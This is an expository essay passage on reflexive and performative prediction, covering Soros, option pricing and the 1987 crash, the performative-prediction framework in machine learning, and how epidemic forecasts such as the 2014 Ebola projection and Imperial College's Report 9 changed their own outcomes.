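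Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, credits Soros with an important advance in describing how the two functions form a pair of feedback loops. Davis contrasts this with standard economics, which he says treats knowledge and action as independent. Some standard models do connect them, since forecasts affect the market price in Muth's model and whether the bank fails in Diamond's. Soros's more distinctive claim is that people's misconceptions can change what a company or a country is worth.

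The theory as a whole is hard to test. Soros concedes that by Popper's standards both his account and orthodox financial theory are pseudo-scientific. He offers his investment record as support, since he treats each investment as a hypothesis that prices can refute. But he reports that this approach worked in public markets and not in private companies, and a good record could also come from skill or luck unrelated to the theory. His account of bubbles also rules out little, because he says a boom may end at any stage and does not say when. A boom that fades therefore fits the theory as well as one that crashes. The narrower claim that share prices affect companies is easier to test, because economists can try to measure *b*.

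Soros proposed that nobody should expect social science to match physics by using the same methods. He partly withdrew this proposal in a postscript, after attending a workshop and reading Beinhocker's (2013) article in the same issue. He still supported it in the short term, to weaken the influence of rational choice theory, but feared that it could do more harm than good in the long term. In *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, Frydman and Goldberg (2013) argue that mathematical models can allow for Knightian uncertainty.

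A feedback loop can be modeled mathematically, as the two equations show. The difficulty is that *b* and *c* may change. Investors who have lived through a crash may pay less for growth, and lenders may become stricter, so numbers estimated during one boom may not describe the next. The theory doesn't show that equilibrium models are always wrong, since Kiyotaki and Moore's is one, but it does count against assuming that a market will be near its equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium is 100 dollars for every value of *c*, yet when *c* is 1.5 the price moves further and further from it.

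### A formula for options

Soros counts economic theories among the beliefs that can change markets. If investors believe markets are efficient, for example, they will invest differently. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a case in which traders used a theory every day.

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who wrote about Millingville's bank, gave the theory much of its present form.

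Simple arithmetic is enough to show the idea behind it. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars and will be worth either 110 or 90 next month, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy the share for 100 dollars next month will then be worth either 10 dollars or nothing. Someone who borrows 45 dollars and buys half a share will, after repaying the loan, have 55 − 45 = 10 dollars if the share rises and 45 − 45 = 0 if it falls, the same as with the option. This costs 50 − 45 = 5 dollars up front, so the option should also cost 5 dollars, however likely the share is to rise. At any other price, traders could sell the more expensive of the two, buy the other and keep the difference.

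If the share could instead rise or fall by 20 dollars, the same reasoning gives a price of 10 dollars. Traders can also work backwards. An option that sells for 7.50 dollars implies that the share will move by 15 dollars, which they call the implied volatility. The real formula allows for continuous trading and assumes that price changes roughly follow a bell curve, which makes very large moves almost impossible. Since volatility is a property of the share, all options on it that expire on the same date should have the same implied volatility.

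### How Chicago prices came to fit

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that Mathew Gladstein, a trader, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening. Actual prices that day were 30 to 40 percent higher, and Gladstein phoned Scholes to say, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked the figures and convinced him that the market prices were wrong, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell overpriced options.

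*An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that the formula at first fitted Chicago prices even less well than prices in the older New York market. By the late 1970s, the differences between the formula's prices and those in Chicago were too small to matter economically.

Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same share that had different implied volatilities. Traders were to buy the option with the lower volatility and sell the one with the higher, which tended to bring the two volatilities together. Economists tested the formula mainly by checking whether these volatilities were equal, so traders who followed the instructions helped the formula pass.

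The formula also helped make some of its own assumptions more realistic. It assumed that traders could buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which American rules prohibited. Regulators later allowed options dealers to do so if their holdings were close to the amounts the theory prescribed. The exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that the theory also ended the association of options with gambling, an association that had made regulators reluctant to allow the exchange. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo conclude in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the theory succeeded because markets changed in its favour and traders used it, not because it described an existing pattern.

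### The crash of 1987

Traders also used the theory for "portfolio insurance", which limits an investor's losses. Suppose the share in the example can rise or fall by 10 dollars in each of two months, and an investor with 105 dollars wants to end with at least 100. The investor buys half a share and keeps 55 dollars in cash. If the share rises to 110 dollars in the first month, the investor spends the cash on another half. If it falls to 90, the investor sells the half share for 45 dollars and has 100 in cash. The investor ends with at least 100 dollars in every case, as long as these purchases and sales don't move the price.

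By 1987 many large institutions were following such strategies, so a fall in prices would lead them all to sell. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent, and the price of the futures contracts that portfolio insurers mostly used fell by 29 percent. The economists Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein calculated that, on the formula's assumptions, the chance of such a fall in the futures price was 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Hayne Leland, who had devised portfolio insurance, recalled his firm's trader warning that making all the sales the strategy required would send prices to zero.

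MacKenzie and Bamford call this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes the world less like it. After the crash, options on the same share with different strike prices no longer had the same implied volatility, and the old pattern has not returned. MacKenzie argues from this against the suggestion that the formula was simply correct and traders took time to learn it, because in that case the fit should not have worsened again after they learned it.

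### How much the formula did

The effects of the formula are hard to separate from those of the exchange because both arrived in the same year. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) compares American options from the 1870s with those from 2001 to 2004. For a share with an actual volatility of 30 percent a year, implied volatility was 54 percent in the earlier period and 36 percent in the later one. To find out when the gap narrowed, Mixon followed options on McDonald's shares from 1971 to 1990. Implied volatility exceeded actual volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards, with little sign of a decline before the opening.

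Mixon therefore gives most of the credit to the exchange, but accepts that the formula was used and moved prices closer to its predictions. One company's options are limited evidence, and the timing can't fully separate the two causes, since Gladstein had the formula's prices on the first morning.

Mixon also found that implied volatility already varied with the strike price in the 1870s. Traders therefore priced options this way without having experienced the 1987 crash, and the uniform volatilities in the years before the crash look like the exception. This fits MacKenzie's view that traders helped produce the uniform volatilities by using the formula. It supports his view of the crash less strongly, because the uniform pattern might eventually have broken down without one.

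MacKenzie and Bamford acknowledge that nobody can be certain how far portfolio insurance worsened the crash. They also agree with critics such as the philosopher Maki that a model does not change a market the way saying "I do" makes a marriage. Their claim is causal, so it depends on historical evidence.

The sociologist Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that it is too easy to show that people "perform" a market, because markets consist of what people do. The other extreme is what MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. That is unlikely, because if a famous economist had priced the simple option at 7 dollars, anyone could have sold it for 7, copied it for 5 and kept 2 dollars without risk. Beliefs can change option prices, but traders who use a badly wrong formula will lose money to those who don't.

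### Models that people use against themselves

MacKenzie and Bamford found a different kind of counterperformativity in the banking crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies had published the models they used to rate bundles of loans, and even let banks download the software. Banks used it to find the bundles that paid the most interest while still earning a high rating. These tended to be the riskiest, because riskier borrowers pay more. Securities made from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, later defaulted about a hundred times as often as one agency's 2006 model had assumed. That assumption had been defensible on past data, but once the models were published, banks gamed them as people game other targets, which changed what the models were measuring.

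People can also use this effect on purpose. The Options Clearing Corporation guarantees every option traded on an American exchange, so its failure would stop the whole market. When MacKenzie visited Chicago in 1999 and 2000, he was surprised to find the corporation using a type of model that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had championed in the 1960s, in which extreme price movements are much more common than under a bell curve. Clearinghouses require traders to keep money on deposit, and they require more when their models include larger price movements. Larger deposits make it less likely that one trader's losses will bankrupt others and cause the extreme movements the model describes, so the corporation hoped that acting on the model's forecast would help prevent it from coming true.

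## Performative prediction: learning from data that the model has changed

The rating agencies' models failed partly because banks chose loans with the models in mind, so the loans no longer resembled those in the agencies' data. Machine-learning engineers usually deal with such changes by retraining the model on newer data. But people may react to the retrained model too, and then the newer data are also out of date. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) asked when repeated retraining stops changing the model and whether the final model is any good.

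### Judging a model on its own effects

A predictive model uses features, such as a borrower's income and debts, to predict an outcome, such as default. Its parameters *θ* determine what it predicts from those features. A loss function ℓ(*z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model does on one case *z*, a person's features and outcome. In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a fixed distribution, and engineers look for the *θ* with the lowest average loss.

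Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of cases once people have reacted to the model *θ*. It resembles a reaction function, but it returns a whole population of cases instead of one number. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* from *D*(*θ*).

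A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on *D*(*θ*), the data that results from deploying it. A company that deploys a stable model and retrains it on that data will get the same model back. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check because it requires data from only one deployed model, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data that would result from deploying it.

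Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the coins are red and half are blue. Without a forecast, red coins land heads 70 percent of the time and blue coins 30 percent. For each percentage point the forecast for red coins is above 50 percent, their chance of heads rises by 0.2 points. Blue coins are the mirror image, so we can ignore them. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

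| Forecast for red coins | Actual chance of heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (best if forecasts had no effect) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

In general, let the forecast for red coins be 1/2 + *θ* and their actual chance of heads 1/2 + *μ* + *εθ*, where both *μ* and *ε* are 0.2 here. Retraining on these data gives a new *θ* of *μ* + *εθ*, so the stable value is *μ*/(1 − *ε*). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2*μθ* + (1 − 2*ε*)*θ*², which is lowest at *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads because a higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and up to a point this outweighs the error from misstating the odds.

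The two kinds of model can also coincide. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes an app that predicts how long a car journey will take. Suppose the journey takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 12, and each minute the forecast rises above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the journey by half a minute. A forecast of 38 minutes on rainy days is then exactly right. It is also optimal, because the journey time has no randomness that a different forecast could reduce.

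### When retraining settles down

If the forecaster in the coin example starts at 70 percent and keeps retraining, the forecasts go to 74, 74.8 and 74.96 percent, and soon settle at 75. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The sensitivity, *ε*, is the most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, which is how much earth someone would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other if both were heaps of earth. In the coin example, raising *θ* by 0.1 turns 2 percent of red coins from tails to heads, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

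The strong convexity, *γ*, is the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss increases with *θ*. When *γ* is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so the data determine the best parameters precisely. The smoothness, *β*, is the maximum rate at which that slope changes as a case changes. When *β* is large, a small change in the data can change the best parameters a lot.

If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data they bring about differ by at most *ε*, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most *εβ*. Since each slope rises by at least *γ* per unit, the retrained models can differ by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is below 1, every round of retraining brings the models closer together. In the coin example, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so each change is a fifth of the one before.

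Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same threshold for gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters gradually instead of refitting them from scratch. Above the threshold, either method can fail to converge. Retraining can also fail at any sensitivity if the loss has no curvature. Suppose *θ* must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is *yθ*, and the outcome *y* is a small positive fraction of *θ*. If *θ* is positive, *y* is positive, so retraining sets *θ* to −1 to minimize the loss. That makes *y* negative, so the next retraining sets *θ* to 1, and the model alternates between the two values forever.

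The condition can also fail when people act on a cutoff. Suppose a school forecasts its graduation rate each year and gives every pupil extra help if the forecast is 50 percent or less. Everyone graduates with help, and nobody does without it. If the first forecast is 0 percent, everyone gets help and graduates. Retraining on that year's data gives a forecast of 100 percent, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The next forecast is then 0 percent. As with Arthur's bar, no forecast is stable.

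### Converging on the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react weakly enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. The paper's example is purely mathematical, but a story makes it easier to follow.

Suppose a music service chooses a level *θ* from 0 to 10 for how heavily it recommends jazz. Listeners' taste for jazz then becomes 0.8*θ*. The service's profit is *θ* × taste − *θ*²/2, and its loss is the negative of its profit. If the service treats taste as fixed, profit is highest when *θ* equals taste, so each time the service retrains, it sets *θ* to the last observed taste.

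| Round | Level | Expected profit if taste stays the same | New taste | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | – | 8 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| In the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judged on the latest data, each retraining looks like an improvement, since 32 is more than 30 and 20.5 is more than 19.2. But listeners lose interest as the service recommends less jazz, and profit falls with each retraining. The process ends at 0, which is stable but earns less than any other level.

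Here *β* and *γ* are both 1, so retraining converges when the sensitivity is below 1. But the stable level is the best one only if the sensitivity is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, a range that includes 0.8, retraining converges to the worst level.

Miller and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the distribution map first and then choose the model. They proved that this needs far less data than trial and error when the model shifts people's data in proportion to its parameters. The service could try a few levels, find that taste is always 0.8 times the level, and calculate that profit is 0.3*θ*², which is highest at 10. But if it has tried only levels up to 5, it has to assume that the same proportion holds at 10.

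### Learning forecasts that match outcomes

The papers of 1954 showed that a correct public forecast can exist, but not how to find one. Perdomo gives a method that learns from observed reactions, however abrupt they are. It mainly requires that outcomes stay within fixed limits and that a forecast not change the features it is based on, though it may change a person's outcome. A forecast of heart disease qualifies, since treatment may change a patient's future health but not how much the patient used to smoke. The second requirement fails for a credit model if applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score.

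Perdomo judges forecasts by a list of tests. Each test gives every case a weight *c*(*x*, *p*) between −1 and 1, depending on the features *x* and the forecast *p*. The forecasts pass if the average of

*c*(*x*, *p*) × (*y* − *p*)

is close to zero, where *y* is the outcome. A test that gives smokers a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 checks whether the forecasts for smokers are right on average. Giving everyone a weight of 1 brings back the requirement of 1954.

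Such forecasts are easier to find if we first replace the public with an opponent who tries to make the forecaster fail. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule for making forecasts, and the opponent, who can see the forecast, picks the person and the outcome. Computer scientists already have algorithms whose average error on every test shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. A real population cannot cause larger errors than the opponent could, so the same algorithms work when people react to forecasts.

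One of these algorithms, K29, compares each possible forecast with past forecasts that were similar and concerned similar people. If low forecasts have turned out too low and high ones too high, the algorithm announces a number in between at which the past errors cancel out. If even the highest forecasts have been too low, it announces 1, and if even the lowest have been too high, it announces 0. After *n* rounds, the forecaster stops learning and picks one of the *n* earlier rules at random for each new person.

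The remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 100 tests and a million rounds, Perdomo's formula guarantees with 95 percent confidence that no test shows an average error above about 0.02. Those rounds require a million people whose outcomes arrive one after another. A navigation app could observe that many journeys quickly, but a school has to wait years to find out whether a pupil graduates.

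Perdomo also shows that when outcomes are yes or no and the loss is squared error, forecasts that pass suitable tests are performatively stable, but they can still be useless. In one example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point away from the forecast. Random forecasts close to 50 percent can then pass every test whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their average loss is about 0.25, the highest possible performative risk in this example.

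Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent would each have a squared-error loss of only 0.01. But if the event is graduation, 1 percent of pupils graduate under the first forecast and 99 percent under the second. A school that cares about graduation therefore needs a loss that rewards it directly, which the framework allows.

### Stability whatever people do

Perdomo's method does not cover people who change their features. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes this restriction with a result about regret, the difference between an algorithm's total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard algorithms, including gradient descent for convex losses, have sublinear regret, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If a company runs such an algorithm for *T* rounds and then picks one of the *T* resulting models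 at random for each case, the mixture is stable up to an average error of regret/*T*.

The proof needs no assumption about how people react, because regret and stability involve almost the same comparison. Both compare the loss of the deployed models with that of a single alternative, on data that resulted from deploying those models. Regret uses the cases the company observed, while stability uses averages over all possible cases, but the differences between the observed cases and the averages tend to cancel out over many rounds.

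In the school example, the forecaster can achieve sublinear regret by retraining on the whole record instead of just the last year. The forecasts are then 0, 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50 and 57 percent, and they keep getting closer to 50. Pupils graduate every other year. A random choice among many such forecasts is almost stable, because half of all pupils graduate and 50 percent is the best single forecast for that record. Its loss is close to 0.25, the lowest possible. But a school that forecast 50 percent every year would have the same loss, and all its pupils would graduate.

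The result depends on the mixture because a single stable model may not exist. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that even when one does, finding it can be intractable if people react strongly.

The number of deployments needed is another obstacle. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year. With the earlier method, halving the error can require four times as many deployments. With the method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), halving the error adds only a fixed number of deployments, roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is needed. The method is promising for a model with 40 parameters, but a model with a million might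 need a million deployments or more. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have, and without convexity even an approximately stable mixture may not exist.

Progress on optimal models has been slower. According to Farina and Perdomo, every known method for finding them relies on strong simplifying assumptions about how people react.

### What happened in Wisconsin

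Most experiments in this field simulate people's reactions. For example, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but calculated applicants' responses using an assumed cost of changing their finances. Kehrenberg and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2026, knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. They warned that doing so could be very expensive or even unethical.

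There is some evidence about single deployments, and the education studies come closest to the school example. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, calculated from more than 40 features. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not tell schools how to use the scores, and nobody systematically recorded how schools used them.

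In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Tolani Britton and colleagues studied how the scores affected graduation. Pupils just on either side of a risk cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff suggests that the label made a difference. The study concluded that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but could not rule out that it had no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite the study more firmly, as showing that pupils just inside the high-risk group were more likely to graduate than those just outside it. If that is right, the warnings were partly self-defeating, as the department intended.

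*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites some experimental evidence from other school systems that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure.

Farina and Perdomo also cite studies of medicine and online search, and call the assumption that predictions have only weak and smooth effects "patently false in practice". The evidence from cutoffs counts more clearly against smooth effects than against weak ones, because a jump can be abrupt and still small. Even with a cutoff, the data as a whole may still change smoothly as the model changes. If pupils' scores are well spread out, a slight change to the model moves only a few pupils across the cutoff, so the statewide graduation rate changes only slightly.

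### Measuring reactions without explaining them

Lucas's followers tried to predict the effects of a new policy by modelling people's preferences and expectations. Performative prediction usually does without such a model. In the lettuce market, a ministry could forecast a price of 10 dollars, observe a price of 7, and then keep announcing the last observed price as its next forecast (7, 8.50, 7.75 and so on) until it reached 8. It would not need to know growers' costs or how they form expectations.

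The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that Lucas objected to how economists came to know their models, not to a lack of dynamics, since the models he criticised were already dynamic. A new policy could undermine the data behind a model. Retraining partly answers this objection by collecting new data after each change. But the new data come only after people have felt the effects, whereas Lucas wanted to evaluate policies that nobody had tried.

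Old data may be little help in predicting a new model's effects. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank that switches to a model with lower estimates of risk and so offers more low-interest loans. The lower interest may allow some borrowers who used to look risky to repay. The bank's old records could not show this if it had always charged such people high interest.

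One response is to use the old model's prediction as another input when predicting the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) covers this approach in its survey. The bank could then estimate how the prediction itself affects repayment. But if everyone with the same features received the same prediction, the records alone cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. The bank would need some random variation in the predictions, a cutoff like Wisconsin's, or an assumption about how people react.

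A guarantee of stability does not fill this gap, because it shows only how alternatives compare on the data that the deployed models produced, not on the data that the alternatives would produce. The music service could prove that level 0 is stable and still not know that level 10 would earn 30.

The original framework also makes an invariance assumption, that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This could fail for the reason Lucas gave. If borrowers learn that the bank retrains its model every year, some may change their behaviour now to influence next year's model, and the bank would be wrong to expect the same reaction as before. Farina and Perdomo extended their result to data that depend on every model deployed so far. Their guarantee then covers only the sequence of models the bank has already used, and the bank still has to predict how borrowers will react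 to the next one.

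## Testing epidemic forecasts that change the epidemic

A bank that retrains its credit model every year can see how borrowers reacted each time. Epidemic forecasters may issue only one important warning, and nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed without it. If the forecast does not come true, it may have been a bad forecast, or people may have acted on it and prevented the predicted outcome.

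Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people, and each infected person infects 2 others on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. The fifth generation of infections will contain 1,000 × 2⁵, or 32,000, cases. A forecaster publishes this figure, and it frightens people into cutting their contacts by 60 percent. The reproduction number falls to 0.8, and the fifth generation contains about 330 cases.

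The forecast of 32,000 cases was almost a hundred times too high, though it may have been exactly right about what would have happened if people had gone on meeting as before. The 330 cases that occurred are not evidence that it was, because they would also have occurred if the reproduction number had been 1 from the start and people had cut their contacts by only 20 percent. In that case, the model greatly exaggerated the danger. *A graph-theoretic framework for integrating mobility data into mathematical epidemic models* points out that a less infectious strain and fewer contacts both lead to fewer cases, so case counts alone cannot distinguish them.

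Someone has to measure contacts separately, for example with a survey that asks people how many others they met that day. If contacts fell by 60 percent, the model passes, since it gives about 330 cases for that reduction. If they fell by only 20 percent, the model fails, since it gives about 10,500 cases. Without such a measurement, forecasters can blame any overestimate on people's reactions rather than on their model.

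### The Ebola projection of 2014

In the summer of 2014, Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) used a spreadsheet model from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to project that the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if there were no additional interventions or changes in behaviour, such as safer burials. They estimated that there were 2.5 cases for every reported one, which would bring the true number to 1.4 million.

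They did not present this as the likely outcome. In another scenario, health workers isolated about 70 percent of patients by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by the same date in January. They wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as planned measures took effect. They also warned that people might change their behaviour spontaneously. They suggested that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, though the figure of 550,000 was for almost five.

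Over two weeks the model did well, erring 9 percent too high for Liberia and 7 percent too low for Sierra Leone. As with the economic forecasts that Lucas discussed, this did not guarantee accuracy once conditions changed. By 31 October, Liberia had 6,525 reported cases, while the model had projected about 23,000 (Washington and Meltzer 2015, *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*). *After Ebola in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team 2016) put the total for the whole epidemic, which also struck Guinea and lasted until 2016, at more than 28,000 cases.

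CDC staff credit the international response with keeping the projection from coming true. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that the international community acted "to ensure that these dire predictions would not be realized". Ten countries had supplied about 2.2 billion dollars by March 2015. *Ebola in West Africa*, another account of the CDC's work, also says the worst-case scenarios helped stimulate the global response. If so, the projection was partly self-defeating, as its makers hoped.

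The timing in Liberia does not fit this explanation well. Kirsch, Moseson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of interventions and the incidence of ebola virus disease in Liberia*, found that new cases peaked in the second week of September and that the reproduction number fell below 1 on 24 September. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) says the projection was published on 26 September. Officials may have seen the figures earlier, but donors had paid out only 106 million dollars in Liberia before the peak, and most treatment beds became available after the decline began. Kirsch and colleagues attribute much of the decline to behaviour changes in local communities. Liberians seem to have reacted mainly to the disease around them, which they would have done without a forecast.

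Other researchers give treatment more of the credit. *Spatiotemporal spread of the 2014 outbreak of Ebola virus disease in Liberia* attributes the decline to treatment units, safe burials and protection kits for households. In Lofa County, where cases began to fall in late August, *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* estimates that a larger treatment centre cut transmission from the patients it admitted by about two-thirds. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* concludes that no single factor explains the result. All these explanations involve something the projection held fixed, so the low number of cases neither refutes nor confirms the projection.

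### Report 9

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on COVID-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team simulated individual people in Great Britain and the United States, with their homes, schools and workplaces. They projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. They called this scenario unlikely and thought people would very likely change their behaviour even without orders.

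The table shows their projections for Great Britain with a reproduction number of 2.4. The ranges come from different rules for when the government switches distancing on.

| Policy | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Three months of isolating the sick and quarantining their households, with four months of distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 |
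| Isolation and quarantine, with distancing for everyone switched on and off over two years | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities also closing | 8,700 to 39,000 |

Each policy came with assumptions about compliance. For example, 70 percent of households would isolate a sick member, half would quarantine together, and 75 percent of people over 70 would keep their distance. Distancing for everyone would cut contacts at work by 25 percent and contacts outside home, school and work by 75 percent. The model kept these figures the same no matter how many people were dying.

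White recounts in *How models change the world* that the British government changed course within days and imposed restrictions. Nobody can therefore check the figure of 510,000 against actual deaths. Checking the other figures would require knowing which measures were in force at each time and how far people complied.

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that the model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. Each influence needs different evidence. Researchers can date a policy from public records, but they have to measure changes in individual behaviour. Influence on advice may begin before a report appears, and Ferguson and colleagues say that their results had already informed policymaking in the weeks before theirs was published. A comparison of Britain before and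 after 16 March would miss that earlier influence.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues also argue that such influence can make a model less accurate but successful in another sense, because it changes the epidemic's course. That is a reasonable aim for a public health model. But a model that greatly exaggerated the danger could change the course just as much, and might lead a government to close schools for no good reason. Whether the change was worth making depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, so accuracy still matters.

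### Caution without orders

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) measured how much Americans reduced their activity voluntarily. It used mobile phone records to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring areas under different legal orders. Visits fell by about 60 percent in the spring of 2020, but stay-at-home orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of the fall. Visits began to fall before the orders, fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and shifted from busy shops to quieter ones. When states repealed their orders, visits rose by a similarly small amount. An update, the Becker Friedman Institute's *Drivers of Economic Decline*, found that later orders had about the same effect as the spring orders (8.9 percent compared with 7.7 percent).

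Visits to shops are only a rough guide to infectious contacts, and the study doesn't show whether people were reacting to forecasts, news reports or deaths nearby. It does suggest that modellers are wrong to assume that behaviour changes only when the law does, which is a common assumption. In *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*, 16 of the 48 COVID-19 models with behavioural components used no data on behaviour. Modellers instead assumed that it changed on the dates when policies began.

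A model can instead make contacts depend on the epidemic itself. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes the loop: reported cases make people feel at risk, so they reduce their contacts, and this reduces later cases. Other models use reported deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others within a week, that one infection in a hundred is fatal, and that people halve their contacts when they hear of 20 deaths a week. If we ignore immunity,

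infections next week = 2.5 × infections this week / (1 + reported deaths/20).

If people heard about deaths in the same week as the infections that caused them, infections would level off at 3,000 a week, because the resulting 30 deaths a week would be just enough to bring the reproduction number down to 1. But deaths come later than infections. If the reports come three weeks after infection, people react too late. Starting from 100 a week, infections reach about 21,800 in week 7, fall to about 60 by week 13 and then begin to rise again. With no reaction, there would be about 61,000 infections in week 7 and even more in week 8.

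An analyst who left out behaviour might attribute the fall after week 7 to immunity or to a weaker virus. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* argues that standard models misestimate both how easily a disease spreads and how many people it finally infects. But adding behaviour does not make a model reliable. Once people are tired of staying at home, it may take 40 deaths instead of 20 to halve their contacts, so this number may be no more structural than the parameters Lucas criticised.

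Researchers have also done little to test these models. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. Of the studies reviewed, 68 percent fitted their models to data, but only 25 percent compared forecasts with what happened. Here too, models that fit the same data about equally well can imply different epidemics.

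### Separating forecasts from scenarios

*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance for American health departments, advises modellers to distinguish a forecast of what will happen from a scenario, which describes what would happen under stated conditions. The distinction makes clear what evidence would count against each claim. For example, if people changed their behaviour and deaths were far below 510,000, that would refute a forecast of 510,000 deaths but not a scenario that projects 510,000 deaths if nobody changes their behaviour.

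Scenarios that specify the policy response can be correct even when no single forecast can. In a simplified example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50 percent. Distancing always prevents a large number of cases, which always occurs without it. As with Arthur's bar, no single forecast can come true, but a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

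After such a statement, the policymakers will choose distancing, and nobody will find out whether there would have been many cases without it. The prediction that persuaded them therefore goes untested, and a forecaster who had invented it would look just as accurate. The approach also assumes that the statement affects cases only through policy. If people read that there will be many cases without distancing, they may stay at home even if the government does nothing, and the statement will then be false.

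### Rerunning the model with what people did

In a more demanding test, researchers archive the model before the outcome is known. Later, they rerun it with the same code and disease parameters, but replace its assumptions about contacts and policies with data on what happened. If the rerun matches the epidemic, the original error came from those assumptions. If it doesn't, changes in behaviour cannot fully explain the error. The test does not show whether the modellers could have predicted the behaviour.

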